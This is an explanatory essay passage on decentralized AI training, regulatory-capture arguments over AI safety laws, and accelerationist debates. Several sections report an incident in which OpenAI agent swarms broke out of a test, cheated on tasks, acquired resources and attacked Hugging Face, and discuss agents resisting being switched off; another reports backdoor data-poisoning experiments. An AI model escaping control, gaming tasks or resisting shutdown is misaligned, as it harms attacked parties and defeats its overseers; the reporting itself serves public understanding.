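Covenant's disputed subnets had also produced Bittensor's greatest technical success. On March 10, 2026, about 70 participants finished training Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter language model, over the ordinary internet. Dare described it as the largest run of its kind. The American company Prime Intellect had led a similar effort in 2024 that produced a 10-billion-parameter model. Lui and colleagues list Prime Intellect as using a central server and no blockchain, so training over the internet doesn't require a token, though a token may help attract strangers.

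The basic method takes two steps, which the participants repeat many times. Each participant i keeps a copy of the model's parameters, θᵢ, and improves it on some of the data:

θᵢ′ = θᵢ − η∇Lᵢ(θᵢ)

Lᵢ measures the model's errors on that data, ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which they increase fastest, and η is the size of the step. The participants then exchange results and replace each copy with a weighted average of all the copies. In a data center, chips can do this after every step because very fast cables connect them. At two bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model is 144 gigabytes, and sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than three hours. Developers therefore have each machine work alone for many steps and then send a heavily compressed summary of its changes.

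Every participant in this scheme also needs a machine with enough memory to train the whole model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or more than a terabyte for Covenant-72B. This may explain why, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*, the smallest machine that could join had eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Such a machine costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, though people can rent one. Developers could divide a larger model among several participants, but the machines would then have to exchange data much more often.

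Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. That is a respectable result for a model trained by a group of strangers, but Llama 2 was released in July 2023 and was far from the best model even then. The leading labs' models had advanced enough by late 2026 to prove new theorems.

The difference in computing power is large too. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each piece of text, and Covenant used about 1.1 trillion pieces:

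6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, are around 2 × 10²⁵, or 40 times as much. Some labs have since gone well beyond that. How soon a network could catch up depends on how fast each side grows:

years to catch up = ln(gap) / ln(network's yearly growth / labs' yearly growth)

If the gap were 200-fold, and the network's largest runs grew tenfold a year while the labs' grew fivefold, the network would take almost eight years to catch up. If both grew at the same rate, it would never catch up. These growth rates are only illustrations, but they show that a fast-growing network may still lag for a long time. To sustain its growth, the network would also have to keep attracting owners of expensive chips who could rent them to the labs instead.

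Opening a training run to strangers also makes sabotage easier. Lui and colleagues trained a small image classifier on data containing a hidden "backdoor", a pattern of a few pixels that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked 98% of the time. The best defense they tried cut its success rate to 51%, but also lowered the model's accuracy on normal images from about 92% to 85% and more than tripled the training time. With 5% of the data poisoned, the same defense failed almost completely. Companies that collect training data from the web face this danger too, but they can choose who works on the model.

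Covenant-72B used hardware from many owners, but decisions were much less widely shared because Covenant AI ran the project. Lui and colleagues found this was typical, as none of the networks they surveyed had a fully decentralized way of deciding what to train. Bittensor's token holders had helped pay for the work but could not make the team stay. FalconX reported fears that other startups would use the network's rewards to build a product and then leave with it.

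### Whether early concentration fades

Defenders of these networks reply that nearly every network starts with a few people in charge, because somebody has to write and fix the software, and early investors hold most of the tokens. Bittensor makes this argument about its own centralized model, which it describes as useful for getting started but says it must give up to fulfill its mission.

Lui and Sun's data give this reply some support. Subnets with more wallets had less concentrated stake (a correlation of −0.67), and so did older ones (−0.59). But the index stopped falling at about 0.08 after six months, which is equivalent to 12 or 13 equal holders. The comparison is also between different subnets, so the older ones may have been less concentrated from the beginning and have survived for that reason. To show that control really spreads over time, researchers would need to follow the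 same subnets for several years and measure:

- the smallest number of independent people or companies that together control half the stake, after grouping wallets with the same owner
- how often delegators leave a large validator that scores miners badly
- how well miners' rewards match the results of blind tests by outsiders
- how much of the computing power in a training run comes from its largest few contributors

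These figures would not show who controls the software. The best evidence of that would be a vote in which token holders or reviewers blocked a change that the Triumvirate wanted, but the rules in force in late 2026 don't give them such a vote.

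## Whether safety rules are a bid for power by large labs

Open and token-funded projects have far less money and computing power than the leading labs, and many of their supporters expect regulation to keep it that way. They accuse the labs of exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules that only big companies can afford to follow. Technology investors have made this accusation most loudly. Some people who want much stricter regulation make a similar one, because they don't trust the labs to help write the rules.

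### Baptists and bootleggers

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its largest firms shape rules to serve their own interests. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in 1971. A few companies can make a lot of money from a rule that limits competition, so they lobby hard for it, while its cost is spread over millions of customers who barely notice.

A rule can also help large firms simply because they are large. If a company has to spend $2 million a year on compliance whatever its size, that is 20% of revenue for a startup with $10 million in sales and 0.02% for a company with $10 billion. The large company comes out ahead if

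m · D > C

where C is what it spends on compliance, D is the revenue it gains from rivals that the rule keeps out, and m is the share of that revenue it keeps as profit. A lab with a 20% margin that spent $50 million on compliance would break even with $250 million in extra sales. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* It would therefore need to gain only about 0.4%. The motive is plausible, but only for rules that really do keep rivals out.

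Capture also needs public support, and *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains where it comes from. Its author, the economist Bruce Yandle, was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. While reviewing federal regulations in the 1970s, he had been surprised to find that companies sometimes worried about losing costly rules. His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they lose their legal competitors for a day. The two groups don't have to coordinate. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also suits a business interest.

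Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He cast people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers, who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open-source competitors. Yandle thought both groups gained, since the Baptists do get the bars closed, but Andreessen thinks only the bootleggers get what they want, while the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong.

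His evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail," but he wrote that the same banks grew much larger after it. The example is weaker than it looks because the big banks fought much of the act, and several had already grown greatly in 2008 by buying failing competitors.

Andreessen also suspected that many of the Baptists were bootleggers, saying that universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to worry. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of its links to researchers who already worked at Stanford and had reported many benefits of AI along with some dangers.

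### The pause letter and Altman's license

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 and asked governments to impose a moratorium if labs refused. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

The 2023 letter calling for a pause fits the capture charge poorly, because the leading labs would have had to stop and their leaders did not want to take part. If anyone signed out of self-interest, it was more likely Musk, who was starting his own AI company and needed time to catch up. In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei still argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers.

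Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, fits the charge much better. He proposed a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses, along with safety standards and independent audits. Licensing is about the best rule an incumbent trying to limit competition could ask for, because a company without a license can't sell at all. Altman ran OpenAI, which was then in the lead. Senator John Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, and Altman answered that he loved his current job.

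Altman told the senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source developers. That is a real concession, but it protects startups mainly while they stay small. To compete with OpenAI at the frontier, a startup would have had to cross the threshold and get a license from an agency that OpenAI had helped to design, though Congress did not create the agency.

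### Who fought SB 1047

The argument became more concrete in February 2024, when California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill's final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to a catastrophe, such as an attack that killed many people or caused $500 million in damage.

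OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should deal with such risks. Anthropic said it would support the bill only if Wiener changed it, and asked him to drop a proposed state agency and narrow the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. Wiener made many of the changes. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, without quite endorsing it. Musk supported the bill.

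Andreessen's firm, a16z, and the startup investor Y Combinator opposed SB 1047 on behalf of startups. Their concern about open weights was serious, because a lab can shut down its own copies of a model but not copies that other people have downloaded. Under the bill, the lab could have stayed responsible for versions that others had modified for less than $10 million. Meta's lawyers might well have advised against publishing its next model. That would have hurt startups that built products on Meta's free models, even though the bill did not apply to those startups.

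Dan Hendrycks, one of the bill's supporters, might have profited from it, but he didn't run a large lab. He directed the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, and had co-founded Gray Swan, a startup that sells safety tools to AI companies. Critics pointed out that mandatory audits could bring Gray Swan customers. Hendrycks said he would give up his shares.

Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Critics who say such rules crush small firms make roughly the opposite complaint.

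### Sacks takes on Anthropic

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a milder bill that mostly required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The Decoder noted that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". Anthropic had also opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws as "too blunt", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025).

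On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had described AI as a mysterious creature that people ought to fear a little. Sacks also held the company chiefly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

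Clark answered that simple rules with size thresholds would protect startups. He said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard but had backed SB 53 because Congress was too slow. Amodei said he wanted to work with the administration and would keep speaking honestly about AI's risks as well as its benefits, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He also said that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. This is true, but a lab that sells to startups could still want to keep them from becoming competitors.

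The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He was not a neutral observer, having been one of OpenAI's first backers and a director of Microsoft.

The dispute resumed in August 2026. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker claimed to have heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense. Kahn reports that Amodei then wrote a post saying his company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier labs and give smaller competitors an advantage. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it requires so much hardware, and said open models are only a partial remedy because running them also requires hardware.

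Sacks replied, in a post that Kahn quotes, that Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to distribute widely, while Sacks and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize". This is the best short statement of the charge, but it is not quite fair to Amodei, who had said in the post Sacks was answering that the rules should leave room for open weights. Sacks also warned that a "DMV for AI" would leave models waiting in long queues for approval while China moved ahead. Kahn repeated a remark Stuart Russell often makes, that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to follow more rules than OpenAI does. Even with those rules, the city has over 3,000 restaurants. Kahn admitted that big chains find the rules easier to follow, but thought that customers were better off with food inspections than without.

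### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since roughly that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

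Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this at once and asked governments to require it of other labs.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models. This would need help from governments, because competitors that agree to hold back may be breaking antitrust law.
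3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all.

The same day, Altman agreed in a post that labs needed to pace the frontier, and he promised to admit evaluators too. Reece (2026) quotes the post in *Pacing the frontier*. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed within hours. Trent wrote that "frontier" is a word that "functions like a moat". Goertzel replied more forgivingly, seeing self-interest mixed with real worry.

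Sacks, who had left the White House in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told the labs to go ahead and slow down. He said that because they were the frontier, nothing stopped them from agreeing not to build superintelligence. But he said they should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to create an approval process that would replace ordinary product liability. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe had already made a similar choice about liability. From December 9, 2026, its rules treat software as a product, and people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. But Europe also has its AI Act, so it has not treated liability as a substitute for regulation.

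The advice to agree without a waiver looked risky within about a week, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built their case from the companies' public statements. They may lose, but the legal problem Amodei raised was evidently real. But a waiver could allow much more than safety requires. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for one "a ruse" and proposed another way to structure talks about safety.

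Jake Gold, an engineer who had worked at Bluesky and Google, accepted that Amodei was sincere and asked him for a greater sacrifice. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) proposed a law requiring open weights for any model a company offers to the public. He expected every other kind of regulation to end in capture because only the labs know enough to write the technical details, each new incident adds a rule that nobody ever removes, and the big companies can afford the lawyers.

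Gold's law would cut the labs' revenue. Any company with enough hardware could sell access to a new Anthropic model without having paid to train it, so prices would fall and Anthropic would have less money and less reason to train the next one. But he exempted models that a lab keeps for internal use. A lab could therefore use its best system privately to build a better one, which is the process that worries Amodei most. Everyone else would get slightly weaker models, with safeguards that a determined user could remove. Gold wrote that there was nothing in his law to dodge, but labs could easily exploit the exemption.

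Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, had similar suspicions but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he believed Amodei was sincere and agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objected to letting the labs design their own supervision. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are large.

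Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000. He argued that an evaluator with the same skills, working alongside lab staff for a fifth of the pay, would eventually apply for a lab job. If the lab's own funders matched the salary, the evaluator would depend on them instead. He compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the books of its client, the energy company Enron, until Enron collapsed. He wanted tougher government enforcement, including by the Federal Trade Commission. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published the same week, Noah (2026) likewise called Donald Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

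Karpf is a little unfair to call the plan self-regulation, since Amodei asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further, outlining federal legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast labs could use AI to improve AI. But Karpf's argument about pay still applies, because a legal right to inspect a lab achieves little if the inspector hopes to work there.

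### Do the leading labs want binding rules?

The large labs mostly lobbied against binding rules, the opposite of what we would expect if they mainly wanted regulatory capture. Altman asked for licenses in 2023, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and put his own money into Leading the Future, a super PAC that announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million to spend on elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Brockman and his wife were its main backers, along with a16z. It set out to defeat politicians who wanted strict AI laws, starting with Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE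 Act, the state's bill on frontier AI. Andreessen's firm and the president of a leading lab were therefore on the same side, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's picture of lab leaders begging for regulation.

The charge fits Anthropic better. It supported SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates in favor of AI safeguards. Its lobbying had also been growing. According to Gizmodo, it spent $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, though OpenAI had spent more in all of 2024 than Anthropic had spent in 2025 by that point.

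This record is still consistent with a subtler version of the charge, that a lab might oppose rules that would significantly burden it and support ones that require what it already does. Karpf accuses Anthropic of this, and SB 53 is a good example. Anthropic gave up very little by supporting the law, because the leading labs had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety plans.

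But a lab with honest motives would often support safety rules too. If it pays for safety testing and its rivals don't, it is at a disadvantage, so it will naturally want the law to require them to test as well. Such a law may also benefit the public. A lab's support would be better evidence of good faith if the rule burdened it more than its rivals. The speed limits that Amodei proposed in November could be such a rule if they applied to the leader first. His lukewarm letter about SB 1047 is weaker evidence, because he wrote it after getting many of the changes he wanted.

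### Do the rules fall harder on small firms?

So far, the laws exempt small firms from most of their requirements. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators first used training costs to decide which developers New York's RAISE Act would cover. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53, including the same revenue threshold. It takes effect in January 2027.

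Covenant-72B, the largest model trained on Bittensor, used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, so a decentralized project could train a model with about 200 times as much computation before SB 53 applied to it. If anything, the revenue threshold means that some powerful companies face lighter requirements. Investors valued the startup Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product and presumably almost no revenue.

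| Proposal | Who has to comply | How it could hold rivals back |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's licenses (2023) | Developers of the most capable models | An agency could refuse a license |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Liability could discourage open weights |
| SB 53 (in force 2026) | Mainly frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Some paperwork as they grow |
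| RAISE Act (in force 2027) | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Some paperwork as they grow |
| Amodei's agreement on pace (2026) | Frontier labs in democratic countries | A shared speed limit could protect the leader |

The two laws are also cheap for the leading labs to break. The maximum penalty for a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes at the rate Kahn reported.

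Gold is worried about what comes later, so today's thresholds don't refute the concern. Legislators could lower them after a disaster. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations also covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper, unless a revenue test excludes the small ones. These are good reasons to watch amendments closely, but weaker reasons to oppose a disclosure law that currently applies to a handful of very large companies.

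An agreement on pace is another matter. Suppose that the leading lab is 12 months ahead of the next one. If the leader alone slows to half speed, the follower draws level after

12 / (1 − ½) = 24 months

If a leading lab and a follower 12 months behind it both slow to half speed, the follower needs 24 months to reach the leader's current position, so the lead doubles in calendar time. Amodei argued in favor of coordination that it would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but to a competitor this sounds like a promise that the leaders will stay ahead.

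How a limit would affect the large labs' power depends on its design. A limit that applied only above a certain level of capability would let everyone else catch up to that level, which would be closer to what Amodei says he wants. If the leading labs negotiated the limit among themselves under an antitrust exemption, it would come close to the cartel Andreessen described in 2023.

### Do the lab leaders believe what they say?

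Some lab leaders worried about AI risk long before they had a market to protect. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei worked on AI risks in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

Their employees seem to believe it too. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building these systems really think AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, said Coxon was right and put the chance of such an outcome above 10% within ten years. Trent reports both remarks and treats this kind of talk as Anthropic's marketing. That seems unlikely, because a researcher quit and a colleague backed his most alarming claim while the company was preparing to sell shares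 to the public.

OpenAI also took the costly step of pausing parts of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Kahn reported in August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. It may have had legal reasons as well, but it would have had less reason to stop if it thought the danger was imaginary.

Andreessen advised readers to watch what these people do, not what they say. They mostly build more powerful AI. Anthropic kept preparing its stock market listing, and Karpf concludes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay it. Amodei answers that if careful companies stopped, authoritarian governments or careless rivals would build powerful AI first. A person could sincerely believe this and also fear AI, but it is a very convenient belief for someone in his position, and it would justify almost anything short of closing the company.

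The warning also comes from researchers outside the labs. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. Bengio, another of the field's founders, is a university professor. Neither would gain much from a rule that kept startups out of the market.

### Whether the motive matters

The charge of regulatory capture may explain why a lab warns of danger, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Andreessen accepted this in principle, writing that it wasn't enough to impugn people's motives. He argued that AI poses no threat to human survival because it is mathematics and code, is not alive and therefore cannot want anything. But AI does not have to be alive to carry out an attack, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face.

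Self-interested support doesn't make a rule bad, either. DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It began supporting international limits in 1986 and could expect to profit from selling substitutes. That made it a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, but the damage was real, and Buterin credits the treaty that followed with the ozone layer's recovery.

Motives do matter when deciding how far to rely on a lab's advice. Outsiders can't easily check a lab's claim that a test is sufficient, or that nobody else needs access to a model. As Goertzel argued, a lab may also favor whatever suits it without noticing. That is a reason to have other people write the rules. Gold doubts that enough other people understand the technology, but Britain's government has recruited experienced researchers to its AI Security Institute, and universities have many more.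 The labs also have less control over governments than the charge suggests. Anthropic spent much of 2025 and 2026 in conflict with the White House, and in June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to one of the company's models.

### Who pays the critics

Andreessen proposed that anyone who earns a living by warning about AI is probably a bootlegger. By the same test, anyone who earns a living from unregulated AI is probably one too, including Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI and helped to fund Leading the Future. Axios asked whether Sacks, who co-founded a venture capital firm, was being hypocritical when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, given that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles. It also asked whether Anthropic was being hypocritical by expressing fear of AI while raising billions to build it.

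In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of corporate lobbying against open AI. At the time, Meta was giving away its models to weaken competitors that sold theirs. Even Gold builds AI infrastructure, a business that would probably do well if every public model had open weights.

The safety movement has financial ties too. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose philanthropy funds much AI safety research and policy work, was an early investor in Anthropic. Dismissing arguments because of financial interest would rule out most people on both sides.

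The capture charge is most persuasive when it comes from people like Karpf, who have no obvious stake in an AI company. But these critics want the government to write stricter rules than the labs have asked for and to punish companies that break them, which a16z would probably oppose even more than Amodei's plan.

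## Whether AI can be steered or slowed without concentrating power

Karpf wants the government to restrain the labs, and Amodei wants the labs to slow down together. Either plan would give somebody the power to hold others back, which is what opponents of central control are trying to avoid. Those opponents disagree about how much of that power the world needs, partly because they fear different things:

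| Position | Worst danger | Who should be able to stop a system | Right pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI builders (Goertzel) | A company or ruler with narrow aims controls the first AGI | The many people who build and govern it | Faster |
| Crypto-AI | A few companies own AI and the data behind it | Token holders, by vote | No common view, though most want more investment |
| Effective accelerationism (Verdon) | One organization gets far enough ahead to rule everyone else | No central authority; users can switch to a competitor | As fast as competition allows |
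| Defensive accelerationism (Buterin) | AI kills or disempowers everyone, or makes someone a dictator | If liability fails, any of three international bodies, for all industrial AI hardware at once | Fast for defenses, with a pause of a year or two in an emergency |

Only Buterin names someone who could stop every large AI at once. The others rely mostly on people abandoning a bad system or outvoting its supporters. These checks may be enough to stop a bad product, but an AI that can keep itself running can continue operating without customers.

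### The debate between Buterin and Verdon

Buterin and Verdon argued about this for over 90 minutes in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast episode released on March 25. The hosts were Eddy Lazzarin, chief technology officer of Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, and Shaw Walters, who created the Eliza agent software. In the episode's description, a16z crypto asks whether acceleration can be steered or whether that is "beyond our control." It summarizes e/acc as going faster because progress is the only path forward, and d/acc as accelerating carefully for fear of losing control.

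The panel was friendly to acceleration, and nobody on it represented the safety advocates who want to ban superintelligence. Lazzarin has also recorded an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause". a16z states on its website that it acts in its own financial interest when it invests in tokens. The four men spent about 18 minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs locally, and about as long on autonomous agents, but only eight minutes on whether to slow AI down.

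Buterin and Verdon agree most on openness. Verdon wants everyone to own a personal AI, and Buterin requires the projects he funds to be open source. Running a model on their own computer protects people from a provider that might read their messages or cut them off. Open hardware extends this protection, because someone who runs open software on a chip whose design is secret still has to trust the chip's maker.

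Buterin and Verdon are both enthusiastic about local AI, but it poses a problem for Buterin's emergency pause because the pause would exempt laptops. He already expected the pause to become less effective as laptops improved, and that will happen sooner if Verdon's company succeeds in making AI hardware much more efficient.

### Can anyone choose the direction?

Verdon doubts that planners can pick good technologies in advance. Buterin's 2023 essay uses three drawings to compare his view with two others. In them, opponents of technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. Buterin sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. He wrote that choosing among them takes "active human intention", because profit-maximizing companies won't find the good ones automatically.

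People can steer technology by paying for what they want, such as vaccines or secure software, which leaves everyone else free to build something different. They can also steer it by banning what they fear, which requires inspectors, penalties and a way to deal with countries that refuse. Donors and investors can pay for most of the work Buterin recommends. Verdon has little reason to object to that work, since it adds to the variety he values. The two disagree mainly about whether anyone should have the power to ban a technology.

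Funding might be enough if it keeps defenders level with attackers. Suppose that attackers' tools improve by 60% a year and defenders' by 40%. After five years the attackers' relative advantage will have grown by a factor of

(1.6 / 1.4)⁵ ≈ 1.95

Giving defense enough extra money to make the two rates equal would keep the ratio steady without slowing anyone. These rates are invented, but the gap is real in software. In a July draft on AI and security, the security engineer Eric Rescorla, writing as ekr (2026), judges that AI currently favors attackers and may keep doing so for some time. He also wants trusted developers to keep publishing open-weight models, because a model from an untrusted source may behave maliciously even on the user's own machine. Spreading AI in this way therefore helps defenders, even while attackers have the advantage.

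### Agents that act on their own

The debate included a segment titled "Autonomous agents and artificial life". Verdon accepts a future that belongs partly to machines, while Buterin prefers tools that need a person to respond at every step.

The question became less abstract that summer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. The agents cooperated in swarms to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. OpenAI disclosed the attacks only at the end of July, and in August the public learned that they had been worse than the company first implied. The three writers want AI development stopped and chose details that help their case, but OpenAI has acknowledged that the incident happened.

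Verdon told Manifold that present systems have little or no drive to preserve themselves. The swarms don't refute this, because an agent might collect computers simply to finish a task. But such an agent can be hard to stop whether or not it cares about surviving, since being switched off would prevent it from finishing.

The panel also discussed cryptocurrency as a "trust layer" between humans and AI. For example, a smart contract can prevent an agent from spending more than $100 a day. This is a useful limit on an agent that handles money through a blockchain, but it doesn't stop an agent from breaking into a server.

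### What a year's delay would cost

Accelerationists argue that people will die waiting for cures that AI could have found, and safety advocates answer that haste could kill everyone. A simple illustration puts the two claims in the same units. About 60 million people die each year, and about 8 billion are alive. Let s be the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent. If a one-year delay pushes every later cure back by a year, it costs about s × 60 million lives in total. Let Δ be the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of human extinction. It then saves an expected Δ × 8 billion lives, and the two sides balance when

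Δ = s × 60 million / 8 billion = 0.75% × s

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 percentage points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |

These are small changes for anyone who thinks the risk is large. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable, and that he said in 2024 he actually thought the risk was above 50%. If the risk is 10% and AI would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay breaks even by reducing the risk to about 9.6%. But if the risk is 0.1%, even eliminating it would save only an expected 8 million lives, so a year's delay would be a mistake if AI could prevent more than about 13% of deaths.

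Each side rejects a different part of this calculation. Andreessen, who called deaths from slowing AI a form of murder, assumes s is large and Δ is practically zero. Verdon also doubts that a delay would make anyone safer. Buterin agrees that delay leads to deaths, but thinks a year gained in an emergency is worth far more than one gained earlier. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. In their view, a single year helps only if people use it to arrange a much longer halt.

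The sum also leaves out the danger that matters most to Verdon, that the machinery for slowing AI will end in tyranny. Let T be the amount by which the delay raises the probability of a permanent dictatorship, and w how bad that would be compared with extinction. The delay is then worthwhile if

Δ − w·T > 0.75% × s

Suppose AI would prevent half of all deaths, and the delay cuts extinction risk by one percentage point but raises the risk of dictatorship by 0.7 points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the net gain is 0.3 points, less than the 0.375 needed to justify the delay. Verdon has said he would rather die than see a world government rule through AI, so he apparently considers dictatorship at least as bad as extinction. Buterin's three-signature scheme is meant to keep the added risk of dictatorship low without giving up the benefit of a pause.

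The formula also omits considerations that favor delay. Extinction would prevent all future generations from being born, and it would kill children as well as the old people who account for most deaths now. An omission that favors speed is that AI may also relieve poverty and nonfatal illness. The formula also assumes that everyone waits. If only careful developers wait, careless ones may use the year to get ahead.

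### Racing now in order to pause later

Some people who take the danger seriously want safety-minded labs to speed up. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular with rationalists and effective altruists, recently defended leaving room for this in a post called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". It is the idea that employees who think their AI company is recklessly endangering the world should resign and warn governments and the press. Alexander wants to preserve what he calls "plan C", which Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarizes roughly like this:

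1. The companies that care most about safety race ahead and widen their lead.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They devote themselves to making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Buterin objects that plan C amounts in practice to the same plan as openly nationalist calls for American dominance in AI. Both assume that "we" are the good side and should therefore get there first. He cites an essay from the 2010s in which Alexander himself distinguished logical debate, which works better for people who are right, from violence, which works equally well for anyone. Buterin wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and he thinks plan C is the opposite. He claims only "medium confidence", but the objection is strong,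 because a lead in AI is useful to whoever has it.

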